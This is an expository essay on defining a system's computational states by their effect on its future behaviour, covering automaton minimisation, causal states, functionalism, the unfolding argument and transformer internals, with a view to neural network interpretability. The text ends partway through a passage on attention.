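# Defining computational states by their effect on the future, and what this means for interpreting neural networks

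## When are two internal states the same computational state?

A computational state is a class of physical states that count as the same for the purposes of a computation. The physical state, or microstate, of a computer, a brain or an artificial neural network is its full condition at a moment, which includes far more detail than the computation depends on. For example, engineers treat one range of voltages on a wire as 0 and another as 1, so a voltage can drift a little within its range without changing the result. A chip's designers chose these classes, but nobody chose them for a brain or for a neural network whose inner workings developed through training.

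One proposal, the causal-role account, is that two physical states are the same computational state when they constrain the system's later behaviour in the same way.

Suppose that one set of neurons fires in a brain, and at another time a different set fires. Has the brain been in two computational states, or in the same one twice? Shai (2022), in *Some thoughts about natural computation and interactions*, answered that the two firings are different states only insofar as they constrain the brain's later evolution differently. If they constrain it similarly, they are similar computational states.

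We define states by their effect on the future so that the definition doesn't depend on an observer. If a firing pattern belonged to a certain state only because someone reads it that way, we would have to say who reads it in a brain. Positing a reader inside the head, which philosophers call a homunculus, doesn't help, because the reader's own states would then need a reader.

Shai had come to this from dissatisfaction with the usual way of talking about brains. Shai's earlier *What do we mean when we say the brain computes?* (2022) describes a recipe that neuroscientists apply to single neurons: find the input (signals from other neurons), find the output (a spike), and work out how one becomes the other. For a whole brain, the input is sensation and the output is muscle control. But a person can sit still in a dark room, with almost no input or output, and imagine an elephant in a pink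 dress dancing the Macarena. Readers objected that this is no mystery, because a brain has internal states. They described it as a function from an input and a state to an output and a new state, which can keep producing novelty from a constant input. Shai agreed that such a function is compatible with the example but said that it still does not explain how the thinking works. Using the function also requires saying what the internal states are. If every microstate counts as a separate state, the description only repeats the physics, and if some of them merge, there has to be a rule for merging.

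### Swapping the labels

Even in machines much simpler than brains, the function an observer attributes to the machine can depend on how they read its outputs. Shai's *Pondering computation in the real world* gives the example of a half adder, an electrical circuit with two toggles and two lights. Each toggle stands for a binary digit. One light comes on when exactly one toggle is set to 1, and the other when both are. An observer who reads the first light as the ones digit and the second as the twos digit will say that the circuit adds, but one who reads the lights the other way round will see a different function.

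| Toggles | First light | Second light | Usual reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | off | off | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | on | off | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | on | off | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | off | on | 2 | 1 |

The circuit itself is the same in the last two columns. Shai compares it with a wooden machine in which marbles tip a series of see-saws and come to rest in positions that show a binary sum. The two machines have very different dynamics, yet people say that both add, so the computation cannot simply be the dynamics. It seems that the computation cannot be any function of the dynamics alone either, because swapping the circuit's lights changes the computation but not the dynamics. Shai tentatively concluded that a computation depends on both the dynamics and an observer.

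Some readers of the post disagreed. One replied that the pairing of colours with numbers is arbitrary, so the circuit does the same calculation under either reading. Another held that the circuit adds whether or not anyone interprets its inputs as numbers, because its parts reliably turn the same input into the same output. In this reader's view, what the digits represent is part of how people use the computation.

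The table partly supports the point about arbitrary colours. Under both readings, the circuit sorts the four toggle settings into the same three groups, according to whether neither, one or both toggles are set to 1. The swap changes only the groups' names, so it would not affect a definition that specified the groups but not their names. But such a definition would establish less than people usually want. It could show that the lights depend on how many toggles are set to 1, but not that the circuit *adds*. I think this is the basic tradeoff of a causal-role definition.

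The same problem arises with an image classifier. Shai imagines retraining AlexNet, a neural network built to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, to detect only whether a picture shows a cat. Its single output unit gives 0.98 for a cat and 0.01 for a refrigerator. It occasionally gives 0.95 for a wooden table, but it is right about 99% of the time, so people say it knows the category of cats. They can say this because someone outside the network interprets a number near 1 as "cat". Shai asks whether anything purely inside the network gives the number that meaning.

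One reader suggested that researchers can find internal features that respond to pictures of cats and reliably push the output towards 1. Shai replied that such work always relies on the researcher's knowledge of the inputs. The researcher matches activity against pictures already known to show cats, but when a person thinks of a cat with their eyes closed, nobody inside their head does this matching. This is a strong reply, but it concerns what a state means. Whether the network is in the same state for a cat and for a refrigerator is a separate question, which we can hope to answer without knowing what either state means.

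### Networks as systems with states

A dynamical system is anything whose condition changes according to a rule. Its state is the information about the present that the rule needs, along with any outside input, to determine the next state. Shai thinks of the brain and the things around it as dynamical systems. For example, a pocket calculator changes state and lights up its screen, light from the screen reaches a retina, and a brain changes state. On this view, reading the calculator is the same kind of process as the calculator's own operation, with nothing special added.

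In *Some thoughts about natural computation and interactions*, Shai applies the definition to looking at a star. The star changes dramatically, but its light affects the naked eye so similarly in each condition that the brain's future is much the same. With a telescope in between, different conditions of the star lead to different conditions of the telescope, the retina and finally the brain. The telescope doesn't change the star, so which differences in the star matter to the brain's future depends on how the systems are connected.

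An artificial neural network is a dynamical system built from layers. Each layer uses arithmetic and a set of weights, which are numbers learned in training, to turn one list of numbers into another. The numbers that the layers produce for a particular input are the network's activations, and their exact values make up its physical state. Within a single run, successive layers act as time steps, because each layer's activations determine the next layer's.

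Most language models are transformers, a kind of network that works on tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token's position a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes as a shared memory state. Each layer reads the stream and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update in two steps:

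h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, at all positions. The attention step, Attn, moves information between positions, and the MLP step (a small network inside the layer) transforms the numbers at each position separately. The stream at any depth is the original input plus everything the layers have added so far. The remaining layers have no other input in that run, so the stream is a natural candidate for the model's state partway through.

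At the end of the run, the model gives a probability for every token that might come next. In next-token prediction, training adjusts the weights so that the actual next token in the training text gets a high probability. Paul Riechers, Shai's co-founder, told Filan (2024), in episode 36 of the podcast AXRP, that a predictor can group together any pasts that lead to the same probabilities for the entire future. Riechers was talking about stretches of data, whereas Shai's question about neurons is about the inside of a system, and a grouping of pasts need not match a grouping of internal states.

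Researchers can change a neural network's internal variables at will, which they can't do with a brain. In an intervention, a researcher sets an internal variable to a chosen value and lets the system continue running. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, which shows that its activity correlates with the input. If changing that activity also makes the model's output more or less related to blue, the researcher has learned about the neuron's effects, which are what Shai's definition concerns.

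Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks do what they do. Barez and colleagues require work in the field to deal with a model's internals and to support causal claims with interventions. Behaviour alone is not enough, because two models that give identical outputs may compute them differently. Shai's *Pondering* post gives a human example, in which two pupils have to plot the height of a thrown object over time. Emmy integrates the equation by hand, while Isaac throws an apple a thousand times, measures its height and draws a curve through the points. Both get full marks, so the marks alone would not show that they used different methods.

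Researchers also can't assume that a network uses the method a person would. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind of addition done on a clock face. It used a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. The obvious parts of a network are not much of a guide either, because single neurons and attention heads (the units that make up the attention step) often respond to several unrelated things, while whole layers seem too coarse. Sharkey and colleagues describe the problem as carving a network "at its joints". In the interview with Mahalingam, Shai said that "we still don't really know what the thing we are looking for is, exactly."

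When researchers find something in a network, they name it, which raises the same problem as the half adder. Barez and colleagues observe that calling one part of a network a "borzoi detector" may reflect a subjective human choice, and that several mechanisms may fit the same causal evidence. A definition of computational states that didn't depend on such names would give researchers something more definite to look for.

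### A narrower question than functionalism

Philosophers have long defined inner states by what they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), functionalism is the doctrine that what makes a state a pain or a belief is its role in a system, whatever the system is made of. This role consists of the state's causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. In a deliberately simple example, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a wish for the state to end, anxiety and, if no stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. Anything with a state in that role can be in pain, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. Behaviourist psychologists had earlier hoped to escape the homunculus by explaining behaviour without inner representations,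 but functionalists brought inner states back as part of the causal explanation.

Shai asks a narrower question than functionalists do. Functionalists want to know what makes a state a pain in any creature, while Shai wants to know when two conditions of one system count as the same state, whatever that state is called. Functionalists also define a state partly by its causes, whereas Shai defines it only by its effects. Two brain conditions with very different histories can therefore be the same computational state if they have the same effects.

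An early version of functionalism, due mainly to Hilary Putnam, comes closest to Shai's idea. Putnam identified mental states with the states in a machine table, a list of rules of the form "if the machine is in this state and receives this input, it goes into that state and produces that output". Each of these is a total state of the machine, so the machine is in exactly one at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most later functionalists turned to another method for this reason. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem, because they usually want to identify parts of a network's total state, and several of those parts can be present at once.

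The proposal leaves three questions open. The first is whether the definition is exact. Shai called the post "ramblings" and deliberately left aside what it means to constrain the future "in similar ways", so the definition doesn't yet specify how similar the futures must be, for how long, or under which inputs. The second is whether the definition is free of observers. Dropping the names of the lights removes one choice that an outsider makes, but others may remain, such as where the system ends, which also worried Shai. The third is whether the definition picks out the variables that interpretability researchers want. Even an exact, observer-independent definition could sort a network's total states into classes without finding anything in them that a researcher could locate, change or recognise in another network.

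## Defining a state by the futures it allows

Shai did not say how alike two futures must be for two conditions of a system to count as one state. Mathematicians had given an exact answer for a simple kind of machine in the 1950s. Two conditions of the machine are the same state if every sequence of inputs would produce the same outputs from both.

The machine has a set of internal states and starts in one of them. At each step it receives an input, such as the press of a button, and moves to a next state. In each state it shows an output, and chance plays no part. Two functions describe the whole machine:

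δ(x, i) = the state that follows state x when the input is i

o(x) = the output that the machine shows in state x

Write b(x, w) for the output that the machine would show if it started in state x and then received the finite input sequence w. If w is empty, this is just the present output, o(x). States x and y are future-equivalent when

b(x, w) = b(y, w) for every finite input sequence w.

Although the formula compares only the output at the end of each input sequence, equivalent states must also agree on the outputs along the way, because the first few inputs of a long sequence are themselves a sequence. If x is equivalent to y, and y to z, then x is equivalent to z, so the states fall into non-overlapping classes. A looser standard, such as "nearly the same outputs", doesn't guarantee this. The inputs and outputs being compared make up the machine's interface.

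### Merging states without breaking the machine

Treating each class as a single state gives a smaller machine, called the quotient. This works only if all the states in a class have the same output and, for each input, lead to the same next class.

Merging states only because they have the same present output can produce a state with no definite successor. Suppose a lamp lights up on every third press of a button and goes dark at the next press. It has one lit state and two dark ones, "one press so far" and "two presses so far". A press leaves the lamp dark in the first dark state but lights it in the second, so a state that merged them would not determine what follows a press.

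Merging future-equivalent states never causes this problem. Suppose x and y are equivalent. Their present outputs agree, because the empty sequence is one of the sequences in the comparison. Now give both states the same input i, followed by any sequence w. Running w from the state after x is the same as running i and then w from x itself, so

b(δ(x, i), w) = b(x, iw) = b(y, iw) = b(δ(y, i), w).

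The middle step holds because x and y agree on every sequence, including iw. Since this holds for every w, the two successors are also equivalent, so the merged class has a single successor for each input.

The definition requires agreement on infinitely many input sequences, but a finite procedure can check it for a machine with n states. The procedure first groups the states by their present outputs. It then splits any group whose members go to different groups under the same input, and repeats this until nothing splits. Unless every state has the same output, there are at least two groups at the start. Each round that splits a group adds at least one more, and there can never be more than n groups, so at most n − 2 rounds can split anything. Sequences of up to n − 2 inputs are therefore enough to separate any two states that differ, and for the lamp one press is enough.

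In *Canonical Functionalism*, Kanai and Ma (2026) give a small example of a quotient. Their machine has four internal states, receives 0s and 1s, and shows whether the number of 1s is even or odd.

| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | even |
| b | a | d | even |
| c | d | a | odd |
| d | c | b | odd |

States a and b both show "even". An input of 0 swaps them, and an input of 1 takes them to c and d, which both show "odd". An input of 0 also swaps c and d, and an input of 1 takes them back to a and b. No sequence of inputs can distinguish a from b, or c from d, so the quotient has two states. One shows "even" and the other shows "odd". An input of 0 leaves the state unchanged, and an input of 1 switches to the other state.

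Kanai and Ma describe the difference between a and b as an implementation detail, but the difference is systematic. If the machine starts in a, it is in a or c whenever it has received an even number of 0s, and in b or d whenever it has received an odd number. A researcher who looked inside could therefore read off the parity of the 0s without error. But the parity never affects an output, so it does not appear in the quotient.

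### Why the quotient is unique

Two systems can have different parts and different numbers of states but the same complete behaviour, meaning that any input sequence, fed in from the start, gives the same output in both. Their quotients are then identical except for the names of the states. Kanai and Ma prove this by constructing another machine from the behaviour alone and showing that both quotients match it.

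Let B(u) be the output after the input sequence u, counting from the start. Once u has happened, what remains is the residual behaviour

Bᵤ(v) = B(uv),

which gives the output for every sequence v that could still follow. Different pasts can leave the same residual. In the parity machine, for example, the sequences 1, 10 and 111 all do, because each contains an odd number of 1s.

We can build a machine whose states are the distinct residuals. Input i takes the machine from Bᵤ to the residual after u followed by i, and the machine's output in state Bᵤ is B(u). This construction depends only on B, so any two systems with the same behaviour give the same machine.

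We can now connect this machine to each of the original systems. If an input sequence u leads from a system's start to a state, we match that state with the residual Bᵤ. If another sequence v leads to the same state, the system behaves identically after u and v, so Bᵤ = Bᵥ and the match doesn't depend on which sequence we choose. Two reachable states have the same residual exactly when every continuation gives the same outputs from both, which is the definition of future-equivalence. The classes of future-equivalent reachable states therefore correspond one to one with the residuals, and their outputs and transitions also match.

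The proof also shows that the quotient is as small as possible, because any system with this behaviour needs at least one separate state for each residual. There is no upper limit on how many states such a system can have. For example, a device that counts the 1s it has received but reports only whether the count is even has infinitely many states, and its quotient is still the two-state parity machine.

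Kanai and Ma leave out states that the system cannot reach from its starting state. Such states have no effect on behaviour, and two systems that behave alike could have quite different unreachable states. A language model's inputs are finite strings of tokens, so this rule excludes nearly every conceivable setting of its activations, including many that a researcher could create by hand.

### An old theorem and a new use for it

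The mathematics comes from the theory of simple abstract machines called automata. John Myhill and Anil Nerode independently proved the central result, the Myhill-Nerode theorem, in the late 1950s, according to the University of Chicago's *CMSC 28000 — Lecture 10*. It applies to machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. Given a set of strings to accept, two strings are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always produces two strings in the set or two outside it. Equivalent strings form a class. A machine with finitely many states can recognise the set exactly when there are finitely many classes, and the smallest such machine has one state per class.

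Suppose a machine has to recognise multiples of 3 in binary, reading the digits from left to right. Each new digit doubles the number so far and adds 0 or 1, so the machine only has to store the remainder on division by 3, which takes three states. A machine that must accept only strings of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s has to distinguish every possible count of 0s. That requires infinitely many states, so no finite machine can do it.

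In 1959 Rabin and Scott built on this work to give an "intrinsic mathematical characterization" of the sets that automata can define. They treated automata as "black boxes" with a finite number of internal states. Rosenberg, in *State*, presents the theorem as an algebraic account of the notion of state, which applies to infinite systems as well as finite ones. Engineers arrived at similar ideas. David Huffman worked out how to minimise relay switching circuits, and control theorists call the smallest system that produces a given input-output behaviour a minimal realisation.

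Kanai and Ma credit both traditions and say that the quotient itself is not new. They add a use for it, which is meant to answer the objection that computation exists only in an observer's interpretation. They call the quotient the canonical functional structure and propose that functionalist theories of consciousness should be about it. They argue that if functionalism is right, two states with the same complete future behaviour cannot differ in any functional property that matters to consciousness. They don't claim that functionalism is right, or say which structures are conscious.

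A lift controller is an everyday example. In the state "doors open at floor 3, with a request waiting from floor 7", pressing one button may close the doors, pressing another may raise the alarm, and the lift will go up next. Two controllers might store the waiting request in different memory registers, or one might be built from relays and the other written in software. They are in the same functional state if nothing a passenger or technician could do would ever make them behave differently.

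Kanai and Ma, like Shai, merge physical states based only on their effects. The resulting quotient still contains information about causes, because its transitions show which inputs lead into each state.

### Two activation vectors, one state

The definition also works when a state is a list of numbers, as in a neural network. For example, a network might have two units with activations x₁ and x₂. Both activations halve at each step, and the output is x₁ + x₂. The network has no inputs, so each starting point has only one future.

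The outputs are 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on whether the system starts from (3, 1) or (1, 3), so the two vectors represent the same computational state.

After t steps the output is (x₁ + x₂)/2ᵗ, so two vectors are equivalent whenever their activations have the same sum. On a graph of x₁ against x₂, each computational state is a diagonal line. The quotient is a network with a single unit, s = x₁ + x₂, which halves at each step. Adding 1 to the first activation and subtracting 1 from the second would change no later output. Control theorists call the direction (1, −1) unobservable.

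Distance between activation vectors is therefore a poor guide to computational state. The vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) are about 2.83 apart but count as the same state. The vectors (3, 1) and (3.1, 1) are 0.1 apart but count as different states, because their outputs start at 4 and 4.1. Single units are not much help either, since knowing that the first unit is at 3 doesn't narrow down the computational state unless we also know something about the second.

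Which vectors are equivalent depends on how the activations change as well as on how the output combines them. Suppose the output weights stayed the same, but the second activation shrank to a third of its value at each step instead of a half. Then (3, 1) and (1, 3) would both still give a first output of 4, but their next outputs would be about 1.83 and 1.5. No two different vectors would be equivalent in this network, because the first two outputs, x₁ + x₂ and x₁/2 + x₂/3, determine both activations.

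### States of a random process

In a random process the same past can lead to different futures, so we must compare the probabilities of futures. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced this version of the idea in 1989. It became the basis of computational mechanics, which studies how much structure and memory a process has. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved its main properties in *Computational Mechanics*.

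They consider a process that emits one symbol after another without end. A history is everything that it has emitted so far. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state when

P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for possible futures of every length.

The causal states, together with the probabilities of moving between them, form the process's ε-machine (epsilon-machine). Its transitions are well defined for much the same reason as before. If the symbol s comes after the history h, the probability of a further future f is

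P(f | hs) = P(sf | h) / P(s | h).

If h and h′ are in the same causal state, both quantities on the right are the same for h′ as for h. So the two histories still share a causal state after s is added to each, which means that the present state and the next symbol together determine the next state.

A process that never emits two 0s in a row, and otherwise emits 0 or 1 with equal probability, has two causal states because only the last symbol affects what can come next.

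| Causal state | Histories in it | Next symbol | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all that end in 1 | 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each | 2/3 |
| B | all that end in 0 | always 1 | 1/3 |

From A, the process moves to B half of the time. It enters B no other way and always leaves at the next step, so it spends half as much time in B as in A.

Shalizi and Crutchfield measure the information stored in the causal states by their entropy, the average uncertainty about which state the process is in. They call it the statistical complexity. Here it is

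−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

With two equally likely states it would be exactly 1 bit. It is slightly less here because A is the better guess.

Someone who knows only the causal state can predict the future as well as someone who remembers the entire history, and no other way of sorting histories allows better prediction. In Shalizi and Crutchfield's phrase, a causal state preserves "every difference (about the past) that makes a difference (to the future)". In the example, uncertainty about the next symbol is one bit in state A and zero in state B, an average of 0.667 bits. Putting all the histories into one class would raise the average to 0.918 bits.

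Other ways of sorting the histories can predict equally well, but they store more information. For example, we could split A by whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. The three states would have shares of 4/9, 2/9 and 1/3, and would store about 1.53 bits. The extra memory wouldn't improve prediction, since the coin is fair in both halves of A.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that, in general, any scheme for grouping histories that predicts as well as the causal states must store at least as much information. If one of its classes mixed histories from two causal states, the forecast for that class would blend two different forecasts and leave more uncertainty than knowing which one applied. Each class must therefore lie inside a single causal state, so the class determines the causal state. If the scheme stores exactly as much information as the causal states, the causal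 state also determines the class, and the two groupings are the same except perhaps in where they place histories of probability zero.

A predictor may need to store much more information than the past gives about the future. In the no-two-zeros process, the states store 0.918 bits, but the past gives only about 0.25 bits of information about the future (0.918 minus 0.667). The amounts differ because a 1 can follow either state, so the later symbols often don't reveal which state the process had been in. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the smaller quantity the excess entropy and prove that it can never exceed the statistical complexity.

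These results assume that we know the exact probabilities of sequences of every length, that symbols and time steps are discrete, that the statistics don't change over time, and that predictions use only the process's own past. They also assume that the predictor must forecast the whole future. A predictor that needed only the next few symbols could sometimes merge causal states without losing accuracy.

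### Histories and internal states

A causal state is a class of histories, while Kanai and Ma's classes contain a machine's internal states. For a deterministic machine with a known starting state, the two kinds of class match, because the inputs so far determine the internal state. The uniqueness proof relies on this.

When a process involves chance, the causal states defined from its output can differ from the internal states of the machine that produces it. Imagine a machine that stores the results of ten fair coin flips. At each step, it prints the oldest result and adds a new one. Someone who sees only the printout can't predict the next symbol better than chance, whatever has been printed so far, so the process has a single causal state and a statistical complexity of zero. But the machine has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible internal states, and no two are equivalent because each fixes a different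 sequence for the next ten symbols.

A process can also have more causal states than its generator has internal states. For example, a random generator with three internal states can produce a process with infinitely many causal states, because different histories can lead an observer to assign infinitely many different sets of probabilities to those three states.

So when a network learns to predict text, the classes of text that Riechers described can differ from the classes of the network's activations. Training may make the two match, but neither definition guarantees it. For example, the activations of an untrained network reading the no-two-zeros sequence also fall into classes, but these needn't correspond to A and B.

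The word "causal" also has a weaker meaning in "causal state" than in "causal role". Shalizi and Crutchfield say they use an extremely weak sense of causation, taken from David Hume, in which one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first. They then relax this condition so that the first event need only fix the probabilities of what follows. Neither version involves intervening in the process. In a follow-up paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) point out that two states can look statistically identical to a passive observer and still respond differently to an intervention. If a network's activations correspond to the causal states of its training data, that is good evidence about what information the activations carry, but it doesn't by itself establish what would happen if someone changed them.

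### Actual and possible behaviour

Future-equivalence compares outputs, but it differs from behaviourism because b(x, w) also covers input sequences that nobody ever feeds in. Suppose the parity machine starts in state a and receives only 0s. It shows "even" at every step, and so would a broken machine that can only show "even". Their records are identical, but a single 1 would make the parity machine show "odd". Its quotient therefore has two states, while the broken machine's has one.

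The same applies to Shai's example of a person who sits still in a dark room and imagines an elephant. Another person in the same room might be thinking about dinner, and the two might behave identically for an hour. They are in different states even if nobody asks what they are thinking about, because they would answer differently if someone did. Kanai and Ma make a similar point about beliefs and pains, which functionalists have always tied to what a person would do under many conditions, not just to what the person is doing.

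In their follow-up, Kanai and Ma describe a "trace player", a device that stores the outputs a system gave on one run and plays them back in order. Its outputs match the system's on that run. With a different input, the original system might respond differently, while the trace player would play the same recording, so the two have different quotients. A lookup table with an answer for every possible input sequence has the same quotient as the original, because its complete behaviour is the same.

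The probabilistic version, the ε-machine, doesn't have to cover histories of probability zero, since nobody will ever observe them. For instance, the ε-machine of the no-two-zeros process gives no prediction for what would follow two 0s in a row. Kanai and Ma's quotient has to cover every sequence that the interface allows, however unlikely. For a language model, the probabilistic version would describe what the model does with ordinary text, while the quotient would describe what it would do with anything a user could type.

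Claims about possible behaviour are harder to test than claims about actual behaviour. A researcher can restore a neural network's earlier activations and run it again with a different input as many times as they like, which nobody can do with a brain, but there are always more continuations to try. For example, a machine could report parity correctly for its first thousand inputs and "even" for every input after that, and no test of a thousand inputs or fewer would reveal the error. If we know that a machine has only four states, sequences of two inputs are enough to determine which of them are equivalent. A large network has too many possible activation vectors for a limit based on the number of states to be useful, and Kanai and Ma accept that practical applications will have to use approximate versions of the quotient that cover only a limited number of future steps.

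## Which futures count: outputs or later internal states

Whether two states have the same future depends on which later quantities we compare. So far we have compared outputs, which are observable from outside the machine. If we compare only outputs, machines that work in very different ways can have the same quotient.

Kanai and Ma give the example of a machine that holds two binary digits, x and y. At each step it shows x, receives a binary input u and updates both digits:

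next x = y

next y = x ⊕ u

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when the two digits differ and 0 when they match. Suppose the machine must handle up to 20 inputs. An engineer could build it with two registers that the machine overwrites at every step. An unfolded version would have a separate component for each digit at each step, 42 in all, and would compute each one only once. A lookup table would store the output for every possible input sequence, which takes 2,097,151 entries.

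The three versions give the same outputs for any sequence of up to 20 inputs, so over that range they have the same quotient. (With longer sequences, the unfolded version would run out of components and the table out of entries.) Kanai and Ma accepted this consequence in *Canonical Functionalism*. They argued that anyone who thinks a complete table lacks something the original machine has must say what is missing and add it to the theory. But an interpretability researcher wants to know which of the three versions is running, and the quotient can't be used to tell them apart.

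We could instead count every internal variable as a readout. Because the comparison includes the present moment, two states would then be equivalent only if all their variables had the same values, which would make them the same physical state. The definition would merge no states, so the quotient would be a copy of the original system.

### The unfolding argument

Consciousness researchers know the first half of this dilemma from the unfolding argument, which Doerig and colleagues published in 2019 against theories that tie consciousness to a particular causal structure. Integrated information theory, for example, requires feedback, so under this theory a feedforward network, where signals only travel forwards, has zero integrated information and is not conscious. But a feedforward network can reproduce the input-output behaviour of any system with feedback. According to *Formalizing Falsification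 for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020), researchers therefore cannot directly test the theory's predictions, because the process that supposedly produces consciousness need not go with any particular behaviour.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, constructed such a pair, a recurrent network of four noisy units and a feedforward chain. The two have identical input-output behaviour at the delay at which they respond, so no number of trials using only inputs and outputs at that delay could tell them apart. However, the recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has none. The researchers calculated that reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 17 trials if one internal unit were recorded, and about four trials if all four were.

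He and his colleagues conclude that we cannot tell which implementation a system has from its behaviour alone, but that we can with other evidence. This seems right about the wiring. However, the recording would show only which network has feedback, not which one is conscious, so it doesn't fully resolve the complaint about testing.

Trained networks can also do the same task in different ways. He and colleagues compared ten training runs of a small language model, Pythia-160m, that differed only in their random seed. All ten models were 91 to 99% accurate at working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The researchers replaced the outputs of chosen attention heads with outputs from a run on a different prompt, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. Replacing one head's output was enough in two models, while four models needed two heads and three needed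 three. In the last model, the smallest set they found had five. These models are not exactly equivalent in their outputs, as the recurrent network and the chain are, because similar accuracy on a task doesn't mean identical outputs everywhere.

### Adding internal interventions and readouts

Kanai and Ma revised their definition in the follow-up paper. They now compare states by how every admissible intervention, inside or outside the system, would change every admissible readout, inside or outside. Write R(x, a, w, J) for the values that readout J takes, from now on, if the system starts in state x, undergoes intervention a and receives the inputs w. States x and y are equivalent when

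R(x, a, w, J) = R(y, a, w, J) for all admissible a, w and J.

Kanai and Ma call the resulting quotient the mechanism-enriched canonical structure. If the only readout is the output and the only intervention is feeding in ordinary inputs, the condition reduces to the original comparison of outputs.

Adding a readout can separate states that outputs alone cannot, such as states a and b of the parity machine. Adding an intervention can also do this, even if the output remains the only readout. Suppose a device stores a 0 or a 1 but displays the stored digit only when an internal switch is on, and displays 0 otherwise. If no input ever turns the switch on, the device always displays 0, whichever digit it stores. If we allow an intervention that turns the switch on, the two states have different futures.

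We can distinguish the three versions of the two-digit machine by trying to hold y at 1 from step 3 onwards, with both digits starting at 0 and every input at 0. In the recurrent version, holding one register does this, and the output is 1 from step 4 onwards. In the unfolded version, setting only the component for y at step 3 makes the output alternate between 1 and 0. Setting the component for step 4 as well gives a steady 1 for these inputs, but matching the held register for any later inputs requires setting the component for y at every later step. The table has no component for y.

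In this example, the revision changes which machines count as having the same structure, but not which states of the recurrent machine merge. All four states were already distinct under the original definition, because the machine's present output reveals x and its next output reveals y.

That verdict depends on what counts as "admissible". A critic could treat setting all 18 components for y, from step 3 to step 20, as one intervention and pair it with holding the register. The two machines would then respond alike. Kanai and Ma reject this pairing because no single component of the unfolded machine plays the role of y throughout. They say admissible interventions and readouts must belong to the system's own physical organisation and cannot be projected onto it by an observer.

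They also set conditions on how we may group physical states. Processes inside the system must produce the transitions between groups, and interventions must change the groups in a lawful way. Causal role, rather than meaning, must define each group, and renaming variables must make no difference. The present group, the intervention and the input must together determine the next group. These conditions exclude a codebook that labels some of the table's addresses "x" and "y", because changing those addresses would not have the effects that changing x and y should have.

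But the conditions don't determine which interventions are admissible, because the requirement that interventions have lawful effects already assumes a set of *admissible* interventions. More than one grouping can meet all the conditions, and Kanai and Ma leave open how to choose between them. In practice, they expect researchers to use scientific theories to decide which variables to test. The revision therefore gives the right form for a definition that includes mechanism, but someone still has to specify the interventions and choose the grouping.

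Treating a system's parts as real makes a large difference in a small example from Hanson and Walker's *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019). They compare two machines, each with two binary units. In the first machine, the first unit computes AND of both units' values and the second computes OR of both. In the second machine, the first unit copies its own value and the second computes OR of both.

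| Present state | Next state, AND/OR machine | Next state, COPY/OR machine |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 |

Each machine has three states that it never leaves and a fourth that leads to one of those three. If we rename the states, the two transition diagrams are identical, even though only the first machine has feedback between its units. Hanson and Walker conclude that the wiring is an arbitrary feature of how a machine carries out a computation, and that a measure of consciousness should ignore it.

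Intervening on a single unit distinguishes the machines. If the first unit is at 1, changing the second from 0 to 1 changes the first unit's next state in the AND/OR machine but not in the COPY/OR machine. Someone who allows interventions on single units will therefore disagree with Hanson and Walker, although both sides accept the same table.

### What the state of a transformer is

For a language model, the usual readout at the output boundary is the set of probabilities for the next token. Two prompts p and q then put the model in the same state when

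P(next token | p, w) = P(next token | q, w)

for every continuation w that fits into the text the model can handle at once.

An exact comparison almost never merges two different prompts into one state, even if they have the same meaning. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result to the next-token probabilities. The definition compares these probabilities even when w is empty, so that case alone makes the two prompts different states.

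The proof treats the distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. A single choice of weights for which the activations differ rules out the first possibility. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore avoid the set where the distance is zero with probability one, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that training by gradient descent doesn't move them into it.

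The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. An engineer could also force two prompts to produce the same internal state by giving two tokens the same embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token at the input. But Nikolaou and colleagues found no matches in billions of comparisons on six models. Merging prompts therefore requires a coarser readout or some tolerance for small differences.

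To find the state inside the model, we have to look at how attention works. At each attention layer, every token position produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Leaving out a scaling factor, an attention head at position t computes

Σ αₜₛvₛ, summed over all positions s up to t,

where the weights αₜₛ are proportional to exp(qₜ · kₛ) and add up to 1. Here q, k and v are the query, key and value. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, gives a general version of this formula. The computation at a new token therefore uses keys and values from every earlier position, at every layer.

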